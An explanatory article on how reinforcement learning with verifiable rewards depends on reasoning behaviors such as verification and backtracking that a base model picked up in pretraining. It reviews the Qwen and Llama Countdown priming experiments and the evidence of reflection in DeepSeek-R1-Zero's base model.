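# Pretraining exposure to reasoning behaviors as a precondition for reinforcement learning gains

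## How language models are trained to reason, and what is claimed about the base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers used this method to build the reasoning models that spread in 2025, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The same recipe improves some models enormously and others barely at all. Several research groups trace the difference to the text the models trained on before reinforcement learning, particularly how much of it shows someone checking a result, abandoning a bad approach or working through a problem in steps.

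### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token. Nobody grades answers at this stage. The more common a way of writing is in the text, the more likely the model is to produce it.

Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but switches to a smaller, more selective mix of data, usually heavy in mathematics, code and text formatted as instructions. The term is new, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it "lacks a standard definition". The paper uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparation for those later stages as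 one purpose of mid-training. The base model is the model after pretraining and any mid-training.

Supervised fine-tuning then gives the base model worked examples to imitate, so it produces answers in the expected form. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually comes last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a way to improve performance where factual correctness matters, as in maths or code. Some developers add a round of preference tuning, which pushes the model towards answers that people rate higher, and some skip supervised fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero straight from a base model.

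The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of Olmo 3, its family of language models, so the sizes of the stages can be compared. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion to adapt the model to long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine. The mid-training data deliberately includes reasoning traces, the written steps that a model produces before its final answer. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore trained on a good deal of step-by-step reasoning before reinforcement learning begins.

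### One problem through sampling, checking and updating

Suppose the training set contains this problem: "A bakery fills 17 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 28. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 74. The model samples four complete answers, called rollouts. In the first, it multiplies 17 by 6, gets 92 and ends at 64. In the second, it gets 102 but subtracts incorrectly and ends at 84. In the third, it adds 28 instead of subtracting it and ends at 130. In the fourth, it also gets 92 at first, then writes "wait, 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so that makes 102", and ends at 74.

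The checking program scores only the final number, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. This is a sparse reward, so the rollout that went wrong in the last subtraction gets the same 0 as the one that misread the problem.

The update must convert those four numbers into changes in token probabilities. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two common algorithms, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus the expected reward. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. To keep each update small, a clipping rule stops adjusting a token's probability further in that direction once it has changed by more than a set fraction.

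Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and compares several rollouts of the same problem with each other. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For the bakery problem, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. In this form of GRPO, every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so training on the successful rollout makes both the correction "wait, 10 × 6 is 60" and the slip before it more likely. Over many problems, slips appear more often in failed rollouts and useful checks more often in successful ones, so training comes to favor checking over slips even without a separate reward for checking.

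But at least one rollout has to succeed first. If all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. The model would also learn nothing if all four had succeeded. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

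### Four reasoning behaviors

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) identified four habits in written reasoning and gave them their usual names. The sample line for each habit here is invented.

- Verification checks a result against the conditions of the problem: "74 left and 28 sold makes 102, which is what the bakery made."
- Backtracking notices that an approach fails, drops it and tries another: "Multiplying these two overshoots every time, so I'll start with the subtraction instead."
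- Subgoal setting breaks off a manageable piece: "Before anything else I need the number of rolls that came out of the oven."
- Backward chaining works from the goal towards the starting point: "The total must be 60, and 60 is 5 × 12, so I need some way to make 12."

Gandhi and colleagues chose these four behaviors because they are easy to identify and differ from the linear reasoning common in language models. They do not claim that the list is complete. They used another language model to count the behaviors, so "behavior" here means a pattern in the text, and a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

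### Pass@k, sharpening and expansion

An accuracy score reports how often one attempt succeeds. It cannot separate a model that never finds the solution from one that finds it now and then, and for reinforcement learning that difference is everything. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

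pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts, its pass@1 is 0.02 and its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 0.92. So a model that almost always fails on a single attempt can still be very likely to solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts.

Sharpening means that training raises pass@1 while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls. Expansion means that both rise. Pass@1 can rise while pass@128 falls if training helps on some problems and hurts on others. For example, if a model has a 2 percent success rate on each of two problems, training might raise one rate to 90 percent and lower the other to zero. Average pass@1 would then rise from 2 to 45 percent, while average pass@128 would fall from 92 to 50 percent because the model could no longer solve the second problem.

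*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across several model families. The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher at k = 1, but their starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The paper concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base model and was bounded by it. *DeepSeekMath* had hinted at this a year earlier with the finding that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples, but not pass@k.

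Pass@k is a weaker measure in mathematics, where a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a larger k gives it more chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a success only when the reasoning is also correct, and reports that reinforcement learning then helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this problem by reading solutions by hand. In a small sample of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model solved at least once, 24 had at least one sound solution. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests, and the base models still caught up with the reinforcement-trained models at large k.

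Some studies have found expansion as well as sharpening. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) saw expansion when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a small base model, and sharpening when they did supervised fine-tuning first. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found sharpening on problems that pretraining had covered and expansion on somewhat harder ones, provided the training problems were of the right difficulty. The base model may therefore limit the gains from reinforcement learning less than Yue and colleagues thought.

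### A weak claim and a strong claim

Writers make two claims about the base model and do not always distinguish them. The weaker claim is that prior exposure to reasoning behaviors makes reinforcement learning faster and more effective, and the stronger is that reinforcement learning produces no gain without that exposure.

The weak claim is hard to doubt, because the update has more to learn from when more rollouts succeed. Bansal and colleagues also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it.

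For the strong claim the usual argument is also about the update. Gandhi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories" and call the initial behaviors a precondition for effective learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, has it that the method "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". As a description of a single update this is right. As a forecast for a whole training run it needs more care, because "never" and "rarely" come apart over thousands of rollouts. A behavior with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from most small samples and will still turn up in a long run. (Even in the experiment of Gandhi and colleagues, the Llama model that lacked the behaviors improved somewhat, only far less than the Qwen model that had them.)

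Gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one competition problem that it initially solved about 4 percent of the time. Its success rate rose to 10 percent when only the final answer was rewarded, and to 92 percent when correct intermediate steps earned partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a family of programming puzzles, in a made-up language, on which their starting model scored zero at pass@128. The model made no progress when only full solutions were rewarded, but it learned to solve the whole family after a warm-up phase that rewarded each passed test.

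This result refutes one version of the strong claim, that reinforcement learning can never produce a solution that was out of the starting model's practical reach. It does not refute the version about behaviors, because the model used by Sun and colleagues had already been through pretraining and instruction tuning, and the experiment did not remove any habits of checking or retrying it had picked up there. A model may use existing habits to solve new problems, so expansion in pass@k is compatible with a complete dependence on behaviors acquired earlier. The boundary-pushing recipe of Cai and colleagues is not a counterexample either. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, but each round included fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning traces from a teacher before the reinforcement learning, which is another way of exposing a model to reasoning behaviors.

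The strong claim, that pretraining exposure to a reasoning behavior is a precondition for reinforcement learning gains, is defensible only if the reward is sparse and the behavior is so rare that the reinforcement learning run ends before the model produces enough successful examples of it. Testing the claim requires varying the pretraining exposure while holding the rest of the training fixed.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

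People often describe gains from reinforcement learning as sudden, and they can mean three different things.

One kind of sudden improvement occurs over the steps of a single reinforcement learning run. After its warm-up, the puzzle-solving model of Sun and colleagues had a success rate below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose rapidly to nearly 100 percent. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern, a long plateau and then a rapid rise, for an idealized learner on tasks of increasing length.

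Gains from reinforcement learning could also change suddenly with the amount of pretraining exposure. Testing this requires pretraining a separate model for each amount. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining text showed simple problems in an unfamiliar setting. Reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to that setting at 0 and 0.1 percent exposure, but succeeded at 1 percent. Because 0.1 and 1 percent are a factor of ten apart, the change between them could be abrupt or just steep.

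*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, as though base models had crossed some threshold.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If halving the exposure merely doubled the length of the plateau, every run would still show a dramatic jump, but given enough steps, every model would reach the same performance, and there would be no threshold in exposure. There can also be a threshold without a jump, if each run improves smoothly but models with slightly too little exposure level off far lower. A fixed training budget can make a gradual delay look like a threshold. If runs stop at 500 steps, a model with a 450-step plateau succeeds and one with a 900-step plateau fails, but both would succeed in a long enough run.

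Leaps between model generations are hard to attribute to exposure to reasoning text, because successive models differ in size, data, algorithms and computing power. Even if a threshold in exposure exists, it would produce a leap only if the amount of reasoning text in the pretraining data crossed it from one release to the next. If different tasks have different thresholds, the average score on a benchmark of many tasks could rise quite smoothly while performance on each task jumps.

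## Qwen and Llama on the Countdown game

The claim that a base model needs certain reasoning behaviors before reinforcement learning can help it much comes from a comparison of two small models on Countdown, a number puzzle. In March 2025, Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford University and SynthLabs gave Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B the same reinforcement learning, and Qwen did much better. After they briefly trained Llama on text showing the behaviors it lacked and repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen.

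### The puzzle and the training run

Countdown takes its name from a British television show. The player must combine a few given numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Half the problems in the experiment had three numbers and half had four.

Gandhi and colleagues picked the game because it tests problem solving more than mathematical knowledge, so it matters less if one model knows more mathematics. Repeated attempts also help in this game. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, count at most 108 different expressions for three numbers and 2,304 for four. If exactly one of the 108 hits the target, a single blind guess succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, and ten different guesses succeed about 9 percent of the time.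 Even with blind guessing, a player who notices a miss and tries something else will do better than one who stops at the first expression, so backtracking and verification should help in this game if they help anywhere.

Both models trained with PPO for 250 steps. Each step used 256 problems with four rollouts per problem, so one run sampled about 256,000 solutions, each at most 1,024 tokens long. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting. Gandhi and colleagues preferred PPO to GRPO because it was more stable across settings, though they noticed little difference in performance.

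Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for Llama.

Qwen was poor at Countdown before reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues tested the same base model on their own set of puzzles, which covers the possible kinds of solution more evenly. It solved 5 percent of three-number puzzles and 1 percent of four-number puzzles per attempt, which they describe as not far from random guessing. With 32 attempts per puzzle, it solved 66 percent of the three-number puzzles and 20 percent of the four-number puzzles at least once. Reinforcement learning therefore had only a small number of correct attempts to reinforce.

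### What the models wrote

Gandhi and colleagues counted the four behaviors by asking GPT-4o-mini a separate question about each one for every solution. Each question included examples, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four behaviors substantially more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times its size. The larger Llama did better than the smaller one overall, but it still rarely backtracked. Scale therefore seems to help with these habits without guaranteeing them. (The 70B model appears only in this count. The reinforcement learning experiments used the two 3B models, so they leave open whether the larger Llama would also have stalled.)

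During training, Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Later in the run, Qwen stopped commenting on failed attempts with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one expression after another until one worked. A classifier that looks for statements of checking will find fewer of them in such text, although the model is still searching.

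Gandhi and colleagues hypothesized from this comparison that certain behaviors in the starting model are "necessary for efficiently utilizing increased test-time compute", meaning the computation a model uses to write a longer answer. This is narrower than the strong claim, and Llama's modest improvement does not contradict it, because Llama failed to turn longer answers into better ones.

Comparing two models cannot establish even the narrower hypothesis. Qwen and Llama come from different companies and differ in their training data and much else, and any of these differences could have produced the gap. Qwen models are also peculiar in other ways, and some improve on mathematics tests even when the rewards are random. The useful part of the paper comes next, when the researchers change the behaviors and keep the model the same.

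### Priming Llama before reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, to solve 1,200 Countdown games in a prescribed style. Its instructions named the behaviors it could use and prohibited the others. They did this five times, which gave five priming datasets:

- backtracking alone
- backtracking with verification
- backtracking with subgoal setting
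- backtracking with backward chaining
- all four behaviors together

For instance, a backward-chaining solution to the puzzle above might start from 32 = 8 × 4 and then look for a way to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Claude often followed the style without reaching the right answer. The models trained on 1,000 of the 1,200 examples in each set, going through them five times before reinforcement learning began.

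After this priming on a thousand worked puzzles, both Llama and Qwen improved substantially under reinforcement learning. Llama closed the 30-point gap and matched or exceeded the original Qwen.

When Llama was primed on all four behaviors, backtracking and verification became more frequent during reinforcement learning, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. Yet each of the fading behaviors persisted when the priming data paired it only with backtracking. The paper does not explain this. A behavior may survive if it keeps appearing in the same successful solutions as backtracking, even if it contributes little, but fade when verification is also present and contributes more.

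All five datasets include backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification, subgoal setting, or backward chaining would have been enough by itself. Much of what the paper attributes to "cognitive behaviors" in general could be an effect of backtracking, which Countdown rewards unusually well.

Priming also gets a model used to the answer format and to writing at length before answering, and either of these might have helped Llama. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with two control datasets, one with empty reasoning traces and one with traces of placeholder tokens that matched the length of those in the all-four dataset. Llama ended at about 30 to 35 percent with either dataset, roughly where it had ended without priming, so neither extra length nor practice with the format explains the gain.

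Training on empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviors afterward. This is the closest the paper comes to removing the behaviors from a model that had them, which is the kind of test needed to show that they are necessary. But the test does not isolate the behaviors. Empty traces train a model to skip written reasoning altogether, so Qwen lost the ordinary arithmetic steps along with the checking and backtracking.

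### Priming on wrong answers

Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with a version of the all-four dataset that contained only solutions with wrong answers, to rule out the possibility that Claude's solutions had taught the model how to solve Countdown puzzles. After reinforcement learning, Llama did just as well as when the priming solutions were correct.

A solution with a wrong answer can still demonstrate the whole search procedure. For example, it can try five expressions, reject each for a good reason, and finish on 31 when the target was 32. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to reach correct answers, because it rewards only the searches that end on the target.

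These solutions are called incorrect only because their final answers are wrong, though. A failed solution by Claude still contains a good deal of correct arithmetic and a correct interpretation of the puzzle. The result shows that Llama did not need correct answers to imitate, but not that the quality of the reasoning is irrelevant. There is no reason to expect the same gain from traces that misjudge every attempt.

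Later work has repeated parts of this without a stronger teacher. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) warmed up Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own solutions to Countdown problems, using correct ones in one run and incorrect ones in the other. After reinforcement learning, the two runs ended only three points apart. *SkillFactory* (2025) rearranged a model's own samples into examples of the wanted behaviors and used them to prime Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model then trained on puzzles with three numbers and was tested on harder ones with four to six. On the harder puzzles, it scored 15.8 percent with reinforcement learning alone and 25.1 percent when primed first. The primed model scored only 2.8 percent before reinforcement learning, so priming had given it a better starting point for learning without making it good at the game.

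### Changing the mathematical text

All the priming examples were Countdown puzzles, so it was unclear whether Llama could pick up the same habits from more ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues first checked how common the behaviors are in such text by having the model Qwen-2.5-32B count them in 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even in these documents, which is not very surprising, since people who publish mathematics usually leave out failed attempts.

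They then used the same model to sort OpenWebMath documents into two groups, one that showed the behaviors and one that showed hardly any. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both groups as a question, first-person thoughts and an answer. The two resulting training sets had 8.3 million tokens each and were similar in format and amount of mathematics. They continued pretraining a separate copy of Llama on each set, then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on Countdown.

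The copy trained on the rich set performed about as well as Qwen and kept showing the behaviors throughout reinforcement learning. The copy trained on the poor set improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama. This is the paper's best evidence for the effect of exposure, because the first copy learned the behaviors from general mathematics text that was not about Countdown and still used them in the game.

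The 8.3 million tokens Llama received are a very small amount of text. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 700,000 times as much. But Llama got them in concentrated form and right before reinforcement learning, so the experiment resembles a very short mid-training stage more than a change to the original pretraining. The same passages scattered through trillions of tokens might have had no visible effect. (*OctoThinker* later prepared Llama models for reinforcement learning with far more mid-training text.) The experiment also does not show where Qwen got its habits, since the researchers did not examine Alibaba's training data.

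The rewriting complicates the comparison. The prompt for the rich set instructed Qwen-2.5-32B to make sure the thoughts in the rewritten documents contained the target behaviors, but the prompt for the poor set did not. The rich set may therefore contain behaviors that Qwen added, as well as those already in the web pages. Llama was also trained on text written by a larger model from the same family as the one it later matched.

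The poor set is a decent control for testing whether the behaviors help. It had the same author and format, so a general benefit from imitating Qwen's prose should have shown up there too, and it mostly did not. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether web pages as people wrote them would have had the same effect.

With only two levels of exposure, the test also has nothing to say about thresholds.

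### Whether the behaviors are necessary

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors are a causal factor in improvement through reinforcement learning. For this game and these models, that seems right. Adding the behaviors changed the outcome, whether through puzzles or general mathematics, and the matched controls did not. But the result covers only 3-billion-parameter models on one puzzle, and another language model did the labeling. The researchers expect the principle to hold in other domains, with the useful behaviors varying by task, but they leave coding, games and creative writing to later work.

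Calling the reasoning behaviors necessary implies that Llama could not have made good use of longer answers without acquiring them first, but the paper tried only one recipe for 250 steps. Llama rarely backtracked. Even a behavior found in one of every thousand solutions would appear about 256 times in a run of this size, though many of those solutions would fail and receive no reward. A longer run, or more rollouts per problem, might have made backtracking more common.

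Park and colleagues did try more rollouts, in separate experiments with GRPO. They also gave a small reward for correct formatting, and with four rollouts per puzzle, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B got stuck earning only that reward. With eight rollouts early in training, it got past this stage in two of three runs. Even then, it did not learn to reason its way to better answers, and generally guessed one expression and filled the rest of its response with repeated answers or gibberish. An independent group using a different algorithm therefore also found that this model makes poor use of its written reasoning when it isn't prepared before reinforcement learning.

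About 50 updates of supervised fine-tuning were enough to change this, and reinforcement learning then went much as it had with Qwen. Park and colleagues suspected that Llama had only needed practice with the format. But their examples listed several failed expressions marked "(Incorrect)" before a final one marked "(Correct)", so a model that imitates them learns both the format and the habit of rejecting failed attempts. The fine-tuning experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of the format and the habit. Gandhi and colleagues found in their controls that format alone did nothing for Llama, which makes the habit the more likely explanation, though the two groups used different training setups.

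The harder results to square with necessity come from the instruct versions of the same models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained several of them on Countdown without any priming:

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 8 rollouts | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
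| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0% | 20.1% | 30.9% | 60.5% |

Llama finished ahead of Qwen under both reinforcement learning algorithms. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reported a similar figure for the same Llama model, which went from 1.8 to 37.8 percent with GRPO. These percentages are not comparable with the base models' 30 and 60 percent, because the training setups differ. Still, Llama's lead here shows that whatever held it back in the original comparison is not a fixed trait of the Llama family. Instruction tuning may have supplied some of the missing habits, in which case the reversal would fit the hypothesis quite well.

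The last column shows results for evolution strategies, a different training method. It adds random noise to a model's parameters to create variants (30 here), scores each one on the task, and moves the parameters towards the variants that scored best. Reinforcement learning can improve a model only once the model writes something worth rewarding. The difference was starkest for the small Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which reached 0.3 percent with PPO and 14.4 percent with evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such a weak model did not produce good enough answers for reinforcement learning to get started, whereas changing the parameters directly can produce a better model to explore from.

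If they are right, the precondition depends partly on the training method, and a weak starting model hinders reinforcement learning more than some alternatives. The size of these alternatives' advantage is uncertain. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 37.4 percent with evolution strategies, almost the same as with GRPO.

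## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and what its base model had read

In the Countdown experiments, Llama needed examples of checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning improved it much. The AI company DeepSeek gave its model R1-Zero no such examples, but during training the model began to write very long answers in which it checked its steps and started over. This suggested that reinforcement learning could create these habits in a model that lacked them. Other researchers then found traces of the same habits in the base model. DeepSeek later disclosed that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

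### Training without worked examples

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. They add in the supplement that answers written by people often leave out reflection and verification. Gandhi and colleagues had noticed the same gap in mathematical web pages.

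The prompt included instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, but none to check the work or try alternatives. A program rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting, and GRPO used the rewards to update the model. *DeepSeek‑R1*, a Chinese translation of the paper, reports that the run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. That makes about 5.3 million rollouts, about 20 times as many as in one of the Countdown runs.

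DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, and a majority vote over several answers raised the final score to 86.7 percent. The average human contestant scored about 38 percent.

DeepSeek-V3-Base started with an average score of 15.6 percent on AIME. If a model solves a problem that often, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one correct answer about 93 percent of the time. AIME problems vary a lot in difficulty, so the average is a poor guide to the hardest ones, but the model clearly produced correct answers to reinforce from the first step. This gave it a large advantage over the puzzle-solving model of Sun and colleagues, which started at zero.

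### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence for new behavior is a passage from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then restarts from the original equation. Guo and colleagues call this an aha moment for themselves as well, and present it as a sign that the model developed problem-solving strategies on its own.

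The passage is weak evidence of better reasoning. After the interruption, the model squares both sides again, and the excerpt ends before showing whether the restart helps. The passage is also a single chosen example. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, complains that "qualitative cherry-picking" often hides the messier statistics of this kind of training.

DeepSeek published counts of ten reflective words over the training run. Three people drew up the list, which includes "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", as well as "but" and "however". Their combined count rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level.

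But answers also became much longer over the same period, and longer answers contain more of most words. Liu and colleagues at Sea AI Lab compared the two models on 500 competition problems and found that correct answers averaged about 5,000 characters for R1-Zero and about 620 for the base model, an eightfold increase. The measurements of answer length and reflective words may not cover comparable answers. If they do, reflective words became no more frequent relative to the amount of text, and R1-Zero reflected more per problem mainly because it wrote more.

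### Jump or climb

The curve mostly rises. Guo and colleagues describe a "steady increase in thinking time", meaning answer length. They also write that the AIME score jumped, but they compare scores from the beginning and end of a run of more than ten thousand steps.

Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels, improved at different speeds depending on the level. Scores on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there. Level 4 scores rose from about 78 to 95 percent, and level 5 scores from about 55 to 90 percent.

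The only real jump in accuracy and answer length came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The model had more room to write, so the jump is not evidence that it had just discovered a new way to reason.

Use of the word "wait" rose more abruptly than use of the other words on the list. R1-Zero hardly used it early in training, then used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and in bursts after step 8,000. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But the bursts began at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit, so the higher limit may explain some of them. And because the total for all ten words rose gradually, the model may simply have started writing "wait" where it had previously written something else.

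### Reflection before reinforcement learning

In February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for the same behavior in several base models, before any reinforcement learning, in *There May not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They gave each model 500 MATH questions and sampled eight answers per question at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), for 40,000 answers per model. They then searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They ignored "wait" because it often appeared in text that contained no reflection.

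Qwen2.5 models produced these phrases most often. DeepSeek-Math and Microsoft's Rho-Math also produced them, but Llama-3.1-8B produced none. This matches the difference between Qwen and Llama on Countdown, although the zero for Llama depends on the method. A month later, the same group used a different list of phrases and found that Llama often wrote "think again".

DeepSeek had not started from any of these models, so Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base themselves with R1-Zero's prompt. This time they combined two detectors, because each made mistakes. A search for 15 phrases wrongly flagged a solution that said to increase a number and "check again", which was part of the method. GPT-4o-mini, which was given whole answers, wrongly flagged a solution that tried one number and then the next. Using each detector to check the other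 removed many of these errors.

DeepSeek-V3-Base showed what the paper calls "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In one answer it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another it wrote "Aha!" So reinforcement learning did not introduce this way of writing to R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, as one would expect if training amplified an existing behavior.

"A decent amount" doesn't give a rate, and Liu and colleagues counted a question as showing reflection if any one of its eight answers did, which makes a rare behavior look more common. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a frequency. On MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsidered its own reasoning about 0.6 percent of the time. If the model answered each problem once, that is three answers. At the same rate, a test with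 eight answers per question would find reflection in nearly 5 percent of questions.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the small pretrained model could reflect more often in the right context. They took solutions by a model fine-tuned on R1's outputs, cut each off just before the word "wait", and had the pretrained model continue. It now reflected in 18.6 percent of cases, compared with nearly 100 percent for the fine-tuned model. Part of this increase is probably imitation, since the pretrained model was continuing text in a style where "wait" is common. But to do that, it must have learned from pretraining that a reconsideration fits there.

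Even if the share of reflective rollouts had stayed at 0.6 percent throughout training, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have included about 32,000 of them. Nobody has published the equivalent rate for DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model, and it may well be higher.

### Whether reflection went with correct answers

Reinforcement learning favors reflection only if reflective answers succeed more often than others, and the evidence that they do in base models is poor. In their February study, Liu and colleagues found four kinds of reflection in answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B: some confirmed a correct result, some corrected a wrong one, some changed a correct result to a wrong one, and some repeated without reaching an answer. They called the last two kinds superficial. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers at every sampling temperature.

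That count does not show that reflecting did any harm. Models probably reconsider more often on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often.

Liu and colleagues made a better comparison for R1-Zero itself by comparing answers to the same question. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. But a model may reflect mostly on attempts that have started badly, in which case equal accuracy would mean that reflection had corrected some of them. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection could help the model explore during training without improving its accuracy afterwards.

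Answer length is an even worse guide. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with GRPO, giving a reward of 0.1 for a properly formatted wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to earn the small reward by finishing within the length limit, so its answers grew shorter. Then it began to earn the large reward by retrying more, and its answers grew longer. A graph of length alone would show a dip and then a surge, which would look like a sudden insight.

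GRPO itself can also lengthen answers. It usually divides the update for each answer by the answer's length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than a token in a short one. When Liu and colleagues removed that division (and a second scaling term) in training Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrong answers became substantially shorter. The division is unlikely to fully explain R1-Zero's longer answers, because it also favors shorter correct answers, and R1-Zero's correct answers grew about as much as its wrong ones.

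### What DeepSeek disclosed

The reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base must have come from its pretraining text, which DeepSeek has described briefly. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues write that they used only ordinary web pages and e-books, 14.8 trillion tokens in total. They add that "some web pages contain a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. They deny adding such text on purpose and say that even the last phase of pretraining used only material crawled from the web.

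The people who trained R1-Zero say its base model had been "exposed to a significant volume of reasoning trace data" because the pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code. In their account, this exposure allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones. This is close to the weak claim about exposure, but they infer the exposure from the amount of mathematics and code, and report no count of checking or backtracking in the text.

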